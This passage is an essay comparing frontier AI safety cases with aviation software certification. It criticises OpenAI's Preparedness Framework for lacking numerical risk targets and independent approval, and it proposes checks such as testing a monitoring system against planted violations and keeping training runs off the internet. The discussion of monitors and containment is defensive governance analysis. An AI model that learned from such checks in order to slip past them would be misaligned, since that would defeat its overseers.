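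One objection is that these safety cases have no numerical target. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far worse than the loss of one airliner, for which the probability limit is about one in a billion per flying hour. Yet the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient and have no figure to settle it.

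Nobody verifies a failure rate for flight software, and a figure such as 10^-9 for a language model would be invented. But the aviation limit still determines the software level and forbids dependence on any single part. A developer could set similar rules now, such as requiring that no single fault can connect a training run to the internet, or that the monitoring system catch at least 99% of planted violations. Testers could check the second rule by planting 300 violations and confirming that the system catches them all.

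The lack of independent authority is harder to defend. A dissent report gives OpenAI something like the independence that DO-178C requires within a company, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Its September proposal for international standards expressly excludes licensing, mandatory pre-release checks and model approval. In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce that requirement.

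Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. This is a reasonable way to begin, since industry committees also wrote DO-178C. But aircraft makers follow DO-178C because they need a regulator's approval to sell an aircraft, and no company yet needs comparable approval to release a frontier model.
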